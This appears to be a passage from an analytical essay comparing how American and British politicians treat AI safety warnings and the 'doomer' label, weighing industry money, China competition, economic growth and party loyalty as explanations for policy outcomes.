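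Vance has come closer than most officials to giving the doomers' temperament as a reason for policy. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He was explaining why the government wanted fewer rules, and although he didn't use the word "doomer", the accusation was much the same. It is impossible to tell from a speech whether he opposed the rules because he disliked the people he accused of hand-wringing, or the other way round.

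Outside the administration, the declaration that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both endorsed had united people who agree on almost nothing else. But its terms were general, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, so the coalition could split over a specific bill. The coalition still shows that the label hadn't made AI safety too politically risky for either the populist right or the left to support.

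### How Britain treats the same warnings

The label has also been used against a British prime minister. The bibliography of *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) includes a 2023 Politico Europe headline in which Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, "tears into" the "AI doomerism" of Rishi Sunak, the prime minister at the time. The word may have been the headline writer's rather than Clegg's. Sunak was a Conservative who had once worked at Goldman Sachs, which made it hard to treat fear of AI as a left-wing cause.

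Sunak held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He also set up a government institute to test such models. Labour kept the institute when it took power, but in February 2025 it changed the name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. Four months later the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the American equivalent, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The word had apparently become awkward in both countries, though both bodies went on testing models.

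On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be close to AI that improves itself without human direction. Jacob Coxon had given a very similar warning eleven weeks earlier, and Trump had called such talk a hoax. Burnham still made it official policy and planned to promote it when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies the following year.

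Britain still has no statute aimed at the most powerful AI models, even though prime ministers of both main parties have endorsed the warnings. A parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The United States, where the president mocks the warnings, has at least two such statutes, both state laws, in California and New York. Lawmakers can therefore fail to act even when national leaders respect the people who warn, and can pass laws despite a president's ridicule, at least where states can act alone.

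The comparison can't isolate the effect of the label, because the two countries differ in so much else. Britain limits campaign spending, so it has nothing like Leading the Future. It also has fewer large AI companies to protect and can't decide by itself how fast the technology develops. A British leader can therefore call for restraint more easily, since it would fall mostly on American companies.

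### Money, China, growth and party

Each of the usual explanations for why the administration rejected the warnings, and why AI bills fail, fits only some of these cases.

Industry money can explain why the White House and some members of Congress pushed for pre-emption so persistently. It explains less well why 99 senators voted against it, or why Bores lost despite having more money on his side. Rouhandeh found that groups favouring faster AI development had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, so they were trying to keep support in both parties. Almost all their attack money went against Democrats. By July, according to Citation Needed, Leading the Future's network had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. But nearly all of that must have been for the campaign against Bores, so it is little evidence of a wider party strategy.

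The argument about competition with China appears almost everywhere. Andreessen Horowitz used it against SB 1047, Trump used it in the executive order, and a super PAC used it to promote Chris Gober to Texans. Unlike "doomer", it appears in official documents as well as in posts and podcasts, which suggests that politicians consider it a respectable reason to give. It may not be their real reason, since senators knew about the competition with China in July 2025 and still voted to let states regulate AI.

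Concern for economic growth fits Newsom's veto best, since he governs the state with the most to lose. It also fits the one clear party division in Newsweek's scores, which is over data centres, because they bring investment as well as higher electricity bills. It explains why Newsom signed a version of the law a year later that was cheaper to comply with.

Party loyalty can't explain what happened to SB 1047, because Democrats wrote and passed the bill, other Democrats opposed it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. In September 2026, Trump took a position that Republicans could follow, which made party loyalty a much more plausible explanation. Even then, some Republican lawmakers broke with him, and his own advisers were divided.

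If the label has changed policy at all, it has probably done so by reinforcing one of these other forces. A Republican who is worried about AI but wants to stay loyal to Trump could use the claim that the worriers are a cult with rich donors as a reason not to listen to them. A lawmaker who wants a data centre in her district could use the same excuse. Both would already have a motive, and might find another excuse without this one.
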